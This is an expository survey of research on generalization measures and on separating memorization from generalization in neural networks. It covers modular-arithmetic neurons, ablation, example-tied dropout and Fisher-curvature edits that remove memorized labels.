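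Combining two measures may work better than using one. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare only pairs in which one network is both less sharp and less complex than the other, and count how often that network still has the larger generalization gap. For 18-layer residual networks without batch normalization, with complexity measured by the size of the weights, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness with infinitesimal perturbations, but in only 3.4% when the perturbations were about half the size of each weight.

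Pruning is a large perturbation too, since it changes each removed weight by its full size. The bound that motivated prunability combines the removed fraction with the size of the weights, so testing the two together would be a natural next step. But for wide residual networks without batch normalization, every combination that Cheng and colleagues tried was wrong in at least 27% of pairs.

### Choosing between networks

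In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested how well each measure worked for picking one network, which is a different task from ranking thousands. They used each measure to select a network whose accuracy would drop little between its training images and corrupted test images, and scored the choice from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst.

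The best measure, a form of sharpness, averaged 0.13. Picking the network with the highest accuracy on ordinary validation images averaged 0.18, and picking at random averaged 0.39. The uncertainty ranges for sharpness and validation accuracy overlap, so the experiment does not show that sharpness is better. Reliability again depended on which training setting varied. In one architecture, many measures did no better than chance at comparing networks trained with different learning rates, but did much better when the networks differed in strength of weight decay.

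These large tests all use image classifiers, and there is less evidence for language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed whether sharpness correlates with generalization under LoRA, a common way of adapting a language model by training a small set of added weights.

### A limit on what any measure can do

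A better formula might fix some of these failures, but a proof in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) limits how much a better formula can help. The proof concerns estimates of test error that depend only on the training set and the trained network. These include prunability and ablation AUC when they are computed on training data.

The theorem uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. If the training set has no more than half this many examples, no formula can guarantee an estimate within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error for every training algorithm and every source of data. Any formula fails to guarantee this accuracy for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data that the theorem covers.

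Suppose a network has fitted its training images perfectly. It might be right on all other images, or wrong on many of them. If the class of networks is flexible enough to allow both cases, the training set and trained weights can be identical in each. Any quantity computed from them would then be the same in both cases, although the test errors differ.

This does not rule out a good correlation among networks trained in similar ways on similar data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend studying specific combinations of algorithm and data, where tight bounds remain possible. But a formula that works there relies on assumptions about the data or the training method that can't be confirmed from the trained network alone. A validation set avoids this problem because it adds new labelled examples.

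## Separating memorizing from generalizing neurons in arithmetic networks

When some training labels are correct and others are wrong, a network can reach 100% training accuracy by learning the rule behind the correct ones and memorizing the rest. An ordinary ablation curve can't show whether a removed neuron supported the rule or the memorization. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of neurons in networks trained on arithmetic, where the rule is known exactly.

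### A rule with exceptions

The main task was addition modulo *P* = 113, where 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. Each of the two inputs runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113² = 12,769 possible sums. Liu and Lu trained on half of them, kept 20% for validation and tested on the remaining 30%. They replaced a chosen fraction of the training answers with random wrong ones. For example, the training set might give 81 as the answer to 100 + 50, which a network can fit only by memorizing it.

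The rule remains learnable even when 80% of the answers are wrong, because about 1,277 of the 6,384 training answers still follow it and the wrong ones are spread across 112 alternatives. A competing rule such as "add the numbers, then add 1" would match only about 46 of them by chance.

The network has one hidden layer. For inputs *a* and *b*, its score for each possible answer *c* is

score(*c*) = *μ*[*c*] + Σ *w*ₘ[*c*] × φ(*u*ₘ[*a*] + *v*ₘ[*b*]), summed over all neurons *m*

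Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights: *u* for the first number, *v* for the second and *w* for the answer. The function φ is usually ReLU, and *μ* is a bias. Removing a neuron deletes only its term from the sum. The networks had between 17 and 4,097 neurons, and the widest had about 1.39 million weights.

### Test accuracy under label noise

Liu and Lu plot test accuracy after 200,000 passes through the training data but do not list the values. Test accuracy fell under heavy noise. Among networks wide enough to fit every label, wider ones generalized at least as well as narrower ones. Stronger weight decay raised the width a network needed to fit the wrong labels, and networks below that width often gave the true answer to a sum whose training label was wrong.

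In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 2,000 neurons on 80% of the sums, with 10% of the training labels randomized, and varied the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label but got no test sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it reached almost 100% accuracy on the correct labels, the random labels and the test sums. At 0.0005, it generalized well and did not fit the random labels, and at 0.001, training failed to converge.

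Over the course of training, the networks of Liu and Lu showed grokking despite the noise, with test accuracy rising substantially only long after training accuracy had reached 100%. It rose sooner when there was less noise. (Salah and Yevick's dropout curves followed such a delay in a network trained without wrong labels.)

At the start of training, the networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones. Wang and colleagues explain this by how often examples that share an input also share a label. Two correct sums with the same first number always have different answers, so they give the network no common answer to reinforce, whereas random labels sometimes match. In the full table of sums, a randomly labelled example shares its label and one of its inputs with about two others on average, compared with only about 0.6 for a correct example when 30% of the labels are random.

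Liu and Lu report the same early order on MNIST, but chance could explain their numbers without any memorization. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one pass. A network that is right 2.86% of the time gives one of the nine other digits 97.14% of the time, so it would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance if they were spread evenly over those nine digits.

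### How waves add numbers

When networks learn modular addition, each neuron's three lists of weights come to resemble cosine waves of a single frequency. An exact solution of this kind exists for the activation φ(*x*) = *x*²:

*u*[*a*] = λ cos(2πω*a*/*P* + α)

*v*[*b*] = λ cos(2πω*b*/*P* + β)

*w*[*c*] = λ cos(2πω*c*/*P* + α + β)

The frequency ω is a whole number, and the phases α and β shift the waves sideways. Squaring the sum of the first two waves and multiplying by the third gives several terms. In one of them the phases cancel, leaving a multiple of

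cos(2πω(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*)

This is largest when *c* is the correct answer. The other terms still depend on the phases, so they average out over many neurons with different phases.

A single frequency separates the correct answer poorly from its neighbours. The table shows the useful term for *P* = 7.

| Answer | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
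| Off by 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| Off by 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| Off by 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a majority vote. Each neuron gives a noisy signal and the errors cancel across the layer, so the rule is a property of many neurons together.

The redundancy of generalizing networks could come from having several neurons for each frequency. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97, which needs only about 49 frequencies. That leaves room for about ten neurons per frequency, and they argue that the extra neurons make the generalizing solution robust to dropped neurons.

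### Keeping one frequency per neuron

Liu and Lu used the waves to separate the rule from the memorized labels. For each neuron of a trained ReLU network, they found the strongest frequency in *w* and kept only that frequency in all three lists. The discarded frequencies formed a second, residual network.

Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the single-frequency network reached near-perfect test accuracy. The residual network kept much of the ability to reproduce wrong labels but contributed little on test sums. So the original network had learned the rule, but the memorized labels masked it in the output.

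The filter turns every neuron into a wave but does not adjust the phases, so it does not supply the rule by itself. If the phases were unrelated, the useful terms would cancel along with the others. In the trained networks, the phase of *w* was close to the sum of the other two phases, as in the exact solution, although the match got worse with more noise.

Filtering also worked on a transformer, the architecture behind language models, though less completely. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights, accuracy on wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, while test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. Accuracy on correct training labels fell only slightly, from 100% to 98.1%.

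*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) had also used the opposite test, deleting a network's five main frequencies. The reasoning was that memorization should be spread over many frequencies, so this deletion should hurt the rule much more than memorization. Collins and colleagues reported the same asymmetry in image classifiers when they deleted the leading directions.

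### Sorting the neurons

Filtering changes the weights inside each neuron. To find out whether whole neurons specialize, Liu and Lu used the following procedure.

1. Give every neuron an importance score.
2. Rank the neurons from highest to lowest.
3. Keep only the top *k* neurons and measure accuracy on the validation sums, for every *k* from 1 to the full width. The *k* with the highest accuracy gives the generalization subset.
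4. Keep only the bottom *k* neurons, and increase *k* until they reproduce a set share of the wrong training labels. This gives the memorization subset.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to cumulative ablation in ranked order. Keeping the top *k* neurons means removing the others from the bottom up, and keeping the bottom *k* means removing the others from the top down. Unlike in earlier ranked curves, each direction has its own kind of data.

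Liu and Lu tried two scores. The first, which Doshi and colleagues had introduced for this task, is the inverse participation ratio (IPR). It measures how close a neuron's weights are to a single wave:

IPR = Σ |*ŵ*[*k*]|⁴ / (Σ |*ŵ*[*k*]|²)²

Here *ŵ* is the Fourier transform of *w*, which splits the list into its frequencies. A pure wave scores 0.5, because its transform has two mirror-image components. A list with equal amounts of every frequency scores 1/113.

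The second score, neuron strength, needs no knowledge of waves. It is an upper limit on how much the neuron can contribute to any answer:

strength = max|*w*| × φ(max|*u*| + max|*v*|)

For example, a ReLU neuron whose largest weights are 0.4 in *u*, 0.6 in *v* and 0.5 in *w* has a strength of 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5.

For addition and subtraction, the two scores largely agreed and worked about equally well. With more noise, fewer neurons scored high and the generalization subset was smaller. In wide enough networks, the generalization and memorization subsets shared no neurons.

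The separation was only partial. Removing low-ranked neurons left a generalization subset that did better on test sums than the full network, especially under light noise, but filtering the full network raised accuracy much more. Filtering the generalization subset improved it further, which suggests that its neurons also carried memorized labels. It still did worse than the filtered full network, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule. The memorization subset reproduces the wrong labels by construction, so its size is more informative than its accuracy.

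Wang and colleagues found a similar specialization during training. They followed the 100 neurons whose weights were most concentrated in one frequency. Most of these neurons' growth came from the correctly labeled examples, and almost none came from the randomly labeled ones.

The choice of score matters more for multiplication, where selecting neurons by strength brought an improvement but selecting them by IPR brought no noticeable one. Multiplication looks like addition only after the numbers are reordered by their exponents as powers of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product, 12, leaves a remainder of 5, which is 3⁵. A neuron could show a perfect wave in this order but look irregular in the usual one.

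The neuron strength procedure still requires labelled data. Step 3 uses correct validation answers, and step 4 requires a list of the wrong training labels, so the procedure can't replace a validation set.

### Separate curves for the rule and the exceptions

Doshi and colleagues had already plotted complete ranked ablation curves for networks trained on half of the sums modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels randomized. They removed neurons one at a time in order of IPR and recorded accuracy separately for each kind of data. Before any neurons were removed, the network trained without weight decay had nearly 100% accuracy on every kind of data.

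| Accuracy on | Lowest IPR removed first | Highest IPR removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training labels | Falls steadily | Stays high longer |
| Correct training labels | Stays high | Falls |
| Test sums | Stays high | Falls |

In the first case, overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, which was the share of training labels that were correct. This would look like serious damage on an ordinary ablation curve, although the network had kept the rule and lost only the exceptions.

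Overall training accuracy is a weighted average:

training accuracy = 0.65 × (accuracy on correct labels) + 0.35 × (accuracy on random labels)

Very different networks can therefore share a point on the curve, as these invented cases show.

| Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on random labels | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 65% |
| 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 46% | 100% | 65% |

A network can also memorize correct answers, so its accuracy on correct training labels doesn't only reflect how well it has learned the rule. A third curve, showing accuracy on test sums, helps identify this memorization. If removing neurons lowers accuracy on correct training labels but not on test sums, the network has probably lost memorized examples.

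These distinctions could change how we read the shuffled-label experiment of Morcos and colleagues. Doshi and colleagues found two peaks in the output scores for randomly labelled sums, one at the memorized answer and one at the true sum. The network gave the memorized answer only because that peak was higher. If random removal weakens both peaks, the true sum's peak could become the higher one while the network still implements the rule. Such reversals could explain some of the faster fall in accuracy that Morcos and colleagues saw with partly shuffled labels, and separate curves would show how much.

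Competition between the peaks can also make an ablation curve rise. With moderate weight decay, Doshi and colleagues' networks memorized only some of the random labels. Removing the high-IPR neurons increased accuracy on those labels, because the rule's answer no longer outweighed the memorized one. With strong weight decay, almost no memorizing neurons remained, and the increase was small.

With batch normalization, by contrast, the low-IPR neurons remained, but the network learned smaller multipliers for them, which reduced their influence. This may be one way batch normalization favours the rule while leaving the neurons themselves mostly unchanged.

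The split by IPR looks cleaner in these curves than in Liu and Lu's results, but accuracy doesn't show all of the overlap between the two groups. Low-IPR neurons also help cancel the unwanted terms that the waves produce, so removing them changed the test loss even while the correct answer still scored highest and test accuracy stayed high.

### Beyond modular arithmetic

Most of Liu and Lu's results come from one small architecture, one modulus and uniformly random errors, and their default setting uses a single random seed. Real labelling mistakes, such as confusing wolves with huskies, are often systematic, and a network might learn them as a second rule.

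There is some evidence that image classifiers can also contain more usable information than their answers reveal. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden activations of networks that had memorized wrong labels. In most of the networks, at least one layer gave higher test accuracy than the network's own output, even though the simple classifiers used the same corrupted labels. But this is weaker evidence of a learned rule than the arithmetic result, because the method also scored well above chance on untrained networks. (Removing memorizing units from image classifiers is a separate test.)

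Evidence from language models is conflicting on whether whole neurons specialize in memorizing or generalizing. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports distinct groups of neurons for the two behaviours in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. Intervening on these neurons could steer a model towards either one.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found much more overlap in a small transformer trained on ordinary four-digit addition with 5% wrong answers. The model learned the rule first, and for a while it gave the true sum even for examples with wrong labels. It then memorized the wrong answers by slightly changing how existing neurons responded. For example, the training set gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Memorizing this reduced one neuron's activation on that sum from 2.07 to 0.18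 but left its general pattern of activity largely intact.

Removing that neuron would also remove its contribution to ordinary sums. Du and colleagues instead restored the activations that the later-layer neurons had before memorization. This sharply weakened the model's recall of the wrong answers and returned validation accuracy to 100%.

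## Removing what stores memorized examples in image classifiers

Researchers can plant wrong labels in an image classifier's training data, remove parts of the trained network, and check whether it stops reproducing those labels while still classifying new images correctly. They cannot sort its neurons by how closely they follow an exact rule, as Liu and Lu did for addition, because nobody can write down such a rule for recognizing a dog.

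### Breaking one prediction at a time

Morcos and colleagues removed filters and measured accuracy over the whole training set. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) measured how few filters they had to remove to change the network's answer on each image. They trained ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed to a wrong class.

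Trying every possible set of filters would take far too long, so the researchers used a greedy search, which makes the best single choice at each step.

1. Pick a training image.
2. Use gradients to find the filter that matters most to the loss on this image and least to the average loss on a random batch of training images.
3. Set that filter's feature map to zero.
4. Repeat until the network's answer changes, and count the filters removed.

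Because tiny changes can flip a network's answer, the researchers averaged its output over five copies of the image with random noise added.

The search covered 1,000 mislabelled images and 1,000 correctly labelled ones. On average, 5.1 filters had to be removed to change the answer on a mislabelled image, and 15.7 on a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, removing fewer than ten was enough.

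This agrees with the 2018 finding that memorization is more fragile under ablation. It also avoids a weakness of the 2018 comparison, whose memorizing and generalizing networks had different training data, because here both kinds of example are in the same network.

But the count does not measure how many filters store an example. Memorized images may lie close to a boundary between classes, as the results of Arpit and colleagues suggest. Removing a few of the many filters that contribute to an answer would then be enough to change it.

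Maini and colleagues also found that removing the filters for a mislabelled image left accuracy on the rest of the training set about 10% higher than removing those for a correctly labelled image. The filters behind memorized answers may be more specialized, but the search also removed only a third as many filters for mislabelled images, which would limit the damage in any case. Comparing the damage after equal numbers of removals would separate the two explanations.

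Whichever explanation is right, the count can help find mislabelled images. Flagging images with low counts gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two existing methods, based on how quickly a network learns or forgets an example, scored 0.87 and 0.93.

### Which layers hold the memorized examples?

The filters the search picked were scattered over several layers, similarly for both kinds of image. This conflicts with *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, which places memorization mainly in the deeper layers and predicts that resetting the last few layers to their earlier weights would restore generalization.

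In the first of two further tests, Maini and colleagues returned one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. The network had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels by the 30th pass through the data, yet returning one of the final layers to its weights from before that point did little to reduce the finished network's accuracy on those labels.

Second, they reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with all the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

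These tests show that most layers can be reset individually with little effect on memorization, but not that the deeper layers can all be reset together. If two late layers both carry the information, resetting only one would change little. The two accounts may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

### Setting neurons aside for memorization

Because ordinary training scatters memorization, Maini and colleagues changed the training to concentrate it in known filters. In their "example-tied dropout", a fixed share of each layer's filters, called the generalization neurons, is active for every image. Each training image is also assigned a small random set of the remaining filters, and each of those filters is active only for the images assigned to it. After training, the researchers switch off all filters except the generalization neurons.

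A wrong label conflicts with what the network learns from similar images. In ordinary training, the average updates from mislabelled and correctly labelled images pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer. A mislabelled image is probably easier to memorize in filters that few other images use, because updates from other images counteract its own less there.

The table gives accuracy before and after the researchers switched off the memorization neurons. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

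| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Correct training labels | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

A network that had memorized none of the wrong labels would still match some of them by chance. On CIFAR-10, the edited network gets 17.3% of the test images wrong. If it has the same error rate on the mislabelled images and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will match 17.3 / 9 ≈ 1.9% of the wrong labels. The same calculation gives 0.1% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. The measured values are only slightly higher, so the edited networks retain almost none of the memorized labels.

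The network also lost 9.1 points of accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Most of the images it newly misclassified were unusual, ambiguous, or mislabelled in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorized them too. The gap between accuracy on correctly labelled training images and on test images shrank from 20.6 to 8.1 points.

The method was not very sensitive to its settings. Across 12 combinations of group sizes, accuracy on the wrong labels after removal stayed between 2.8% and 6.9%. Larger generalization groups kept more of the correct training labels but also more of the wrong ones. Ordinary dropout with a comparable share of active neurons still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels.

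Example-tied dropout shows that a network can keep memorization apart from general ability if training arranges it. An ordinary network need not contain any such group of filters. There is also evidence from other kinds of model that the separation can be costly or absent:

- *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes language models in which repeated text updated only one group of neurons and all other text updated only another. These models did worse than a standard one even before any removal, and as training progressed, their loss on new text became sensitive to removing the memorization neurons. Some neurons apparently need to learn from everything, as the generalization neurons in example-tied dropout do.
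- In image generators, *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that very different patterns of activation can produce the same memorized image, so activity is a poor guide to which neurons to remove.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) adds extra neurons only when someone wants to remove bad data from a trained classifier. The method redirects the corrupted examples to the new neurons, then discards or deactivates those neurons. It worked well on both random errors and errors with a common pattern, and when different shares of the corrupted data were known in advance. Earlier methods failed outside the cases they were designed for.

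### Reading true labels from a memorizing network

Removing memorization can help only if the network still contains information that generalizes better. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such information by classifying images from the activations of a hidden layer instead of using the network's output.

For each class, they collect the layer's activations on the training images with that label and use PCA to find the directions that explain 99% of the variance. These directions span a subspace through the origin. They then project a new image's activations onto each class's subspace, measure the angle between the original and the projection, and choose the class with the smallest angle. For example, suppose a layer gives the activations (3, 4) and the subspaces for two classes are the first and second axes. The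 angles are about 53° and 37°, so they choose the second class.

The method can work even when it uses the same corrupted labels as the network. Suppose each label in a ten-class dataset has an 80% chance of being replaced by a random one. About 72% of the labels are then wrong, but an image is still 3.5 times as likely to have its true label as any particular wrong one (28% versus 8%). Pictures of dogs are therefore still the largest group among the images labelled "dog".

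The researchers also tried the method with subspaces built from the true labels, which the network was not trained on. The table gives test accuracy for the best layer.

| Network and data | Labels randomized | Network's own output | Layer, corrupted labels | Layer, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 40% | 73.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 80% | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
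| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 61.4% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 68.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 40% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 80% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Choosing the best layer by its test accuracy inflates these figures slightly. A bigger problem is that the method also does well on untrained networks. On MNIST with 80% of the labels randomized, no layer of the trained network beat the untrained one when both used corrupted labels, so the rise from 32.1% to 83.4% is not evidence that training preserved anything. Similarly, Ketha and Ramaswamy report in their later paper that, with heavy corruption, some early layers of ResNet-18 gave better test accuracy before training than the network reached at its best.

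The comparison using true labels is more convincing. In every network that Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this way, at least one trained layer did better than the untrained network. Training on wrong labels had therefore made that layer more useful for recognizing true classes, even though the output got worse.

A layer can also hold both memorized labels and general information. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels randomized, the method beat the network by 14 points on new images, but it corrected only 1.2% of the wrong labels on the training images because the layer had memorized them.

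Ketha and Ramaswamy followed networks through training to see when this hidden ability arises. In most of them, the test accuracy of the hidden layers and the output rose together early on. As memorization set in, the output's test accuracy fell sharply, while the best hidden layers lost less accuracy and levelled off. They then used a simpler, linear version of their method to rewrite the output layer's weights. In many cases this improved the network's test accuracy without further training or removing any filters.

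### Removing directions in weight space

Another approach is to look for memorization in combinations of weights. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights.

Think of the weights of one layer as a single long list *w*. If we change them by a small step *d*, the average change in the predictions, measured by KL divergence, is about

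½ *d*ᵀ*Fd*, where *F* is the Fisher matrix

*F* has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the predictions respond to a step that way. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and call them *u*₁, *u*₂, and so on. Keeping the top *k* directions replaces the weights by

(*u*₁ · *w*) *u*₁ + … + (*u*ₖ · *w*) *u*ₖ

The matrix might separate memorization from general ability because it is an average over images. Suppose the sensitivity to one direction is 1 on each of 50,000 images, so its average is 1. If the sensitivity to another direction is 100 on one memorized image and 0 on all the others, its average is only 0.002. That second direction ends up near the bottom of the list, even though the memorized image is very sensitive to it.

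Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this reasoning a year earlier. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the images. They then edited the fully connected blocks in its first and last layers, keeping the directions that accounted for 75% of the total curvature. For comparison, they tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps the largest components of the weights without using images.

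| | Gives the wrong training label | Gives the true label of those images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The same network trained without random labels reached 77.2% validation accuracy, so the edit recovered nearly half of the loss without retraining. Some memorization remained, because the edited network's predictions still matched 3.5% of the wrong labels, while random mistakes among 1,000 classes would match well under 0.1%.

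Bernstein and colleagues used a much smaller network, ResNet-20, and could compute the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, whereas Merullo and colleagues had used an approximation. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10. The network had to memorize these images, and it reached 100% training accuracy. When they kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, which has 432 weights in the standard design, accuracy on the noise images fell below 30% while accuracy on real images stayed near its maximum. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff separated the two.

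The network was also trained with wrong labels on 10% of the real images. Keeping only the top directions of the first layer removed just part of the memorization, but the network then predicted the true labels of the mislabelled images at a rate well above chance.

The clearest gain in generalization came from a small transformer trained on a different problem. Each input was a series of examples that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. It first learned to work out new rules from the examples, then got worse at this as it memorized the rules in its training set. Editing one fully connected block recovered roughly half of what it had lost on new rules but made it less accurate on the memorized ones. The same edit to any other part of the model made it worse on both new and memorized rules.

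### Why clean data helps

The separation depended on which images the researchers used to compute the Fisher matrix. In one of ResNet-20's late convolutional layers, the separation was clear when they used only correctly labelled images and weaker when they included mislabelled ones. When they edited all the layers together, the separation disappeared if they included the mislabelled images.

The Fisher matrix uses the network's own predictions, not the training labels, so a wrong label has no direct effect on it. But the network predicts the memorized answer on a mislabelled image, so including that image in the average adds the directions that support this answer. The noise images were easier to separate because they looked nothing like photographs and contributed mostly to the bottom of the first layer's list, whereas mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout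 the list.

The edit has limited practical value because someone who already knows which labels are correct could also retrain on those images alone. Computing the curvature did not require knowing which examples were memorized, but Merullo and colleagues used that information to choose which layers to edit.

Bernstein and colleagues also explain, with a simple linear model, why an edit can improve generalization and why it sometimes fails. The model has *r* informative inputs and *d* "barcode" inputs, which are random numbers that identify a training example but say nothing about its label. Fitting *n* examples with noisy labels gives the barcodes some weight by accident. Deleting them afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

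(variance of the label noise) × *d* / (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

With 1,000 examples, 10 informative inputs and 400 barcodes, the reduction is 400 / 589 ≈ 0.68 times the noise variance. In a real network, an experimenter can't see which inputs are barcodes and has to choose which directions to delete by their size. Each barcode has a variance of 1, and an informative input can't be reliably separated from the barcodes if its variance is below 1 + √(*d* / (*n* − *r*)), or about 1.64 in this example. Deleting small directions then removes useful information too. Keeping every direction can be best when few labels are wrong, but when more are wrong, the error is lowest with an intermediate number of directions.

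The researchers do not present their method as a practical guide to editing models. They tested small networks with artificial noise, ignored interactions between layers, and warn that the pattern across layers may change in larger models. The Fisher matrix describes the effects of small changes to the weights, but deleting most of a layer's directions is a large change. The researchers leave open why the method works as well as it does.

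### Directions compared with filters

Removing a filter sets one block of weights to zero. A Fisher direction usually mixes weights from many filters, so removing it changes each of those filters slightly without removing any of them.

Removing a filter can fail to remove a memorized image when the memorization is spread across several filters. Suppose a layer has two filters with one weight each. The general pattern needs both weights to be 3, but memorizing one image has added 1 to the first and subtracted 1 from the second, so they are 4 and 2. Removing the direction in which the weights differ restores both to 3. Removing the first filter instead leaves 0 and 2. The average of the weights, which is the general part, falls from 3 to 1, but each weight still differs from the average by 1, so the memorized part is as large as before. Removing the second filter leaves 4 and 0, which differ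 from their average by 2, so the memorized part doubles.

In an ordinary network, filters are just one set of axes, and memorization need not line up with them. Example-tied dropout avoids this problem by making memorization line up with whole filters during training.

Merullo and colleagues used an approximation that also connects weight directions with activation directions, by combining the main directions of the activations entering a layer with those of the gradients coming back to it. Their edit is therefore related to the experiments in which Collins and colleagues kept only a layer's leading activation directions, but it also accounts for how strongly the output responds.

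No study seems to have removed both filters and Fisher directions from the same image classifier. The closest comparison is in a language model with 7 billion weights. Merullo and colleagues tested their curvature edit against a method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to delete. On held-out passages from the same source, the curvature edit cut exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4%, and weight deletion cut it to 6.0%. On famous quotations, which were not on the list, the curvature edit cut recitation to 16.1%, but weight deletion cut it only to 60.0%. This favours removing directions, though weight deletion may have done worse because it learned from a particular list.

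After the curvature edit, the language model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 66–74% on arithmetic and 74–86% on recalling facts without a source text. Recall of rare facts fell most. A direction that few examples use may hold a memorized passage, but it may also hold a rarely used skill or fact. The researchers add that further training may bring back deleted memories.

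In the closest counterpart to the greedy filter search, Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix for one image at a time and deleted its top directions. With ten classes, such a matrix has at most nine directions that affect the predictions. As in the filter search, memorized examples were easier to disrupt than ordinary ones, and mislabelled images returned to their true label more often than they kept the wrong one.

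After nine directions were deleted for one mislabelled photograph, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled set their assigned wrong labels, so each of these memories was largely separate. The same procedure for one noise image reduced accuracy on the set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on real test images fell by less than one percentage point. The network had apparently stored the noise images partly in shared directions, even though each had a random label.
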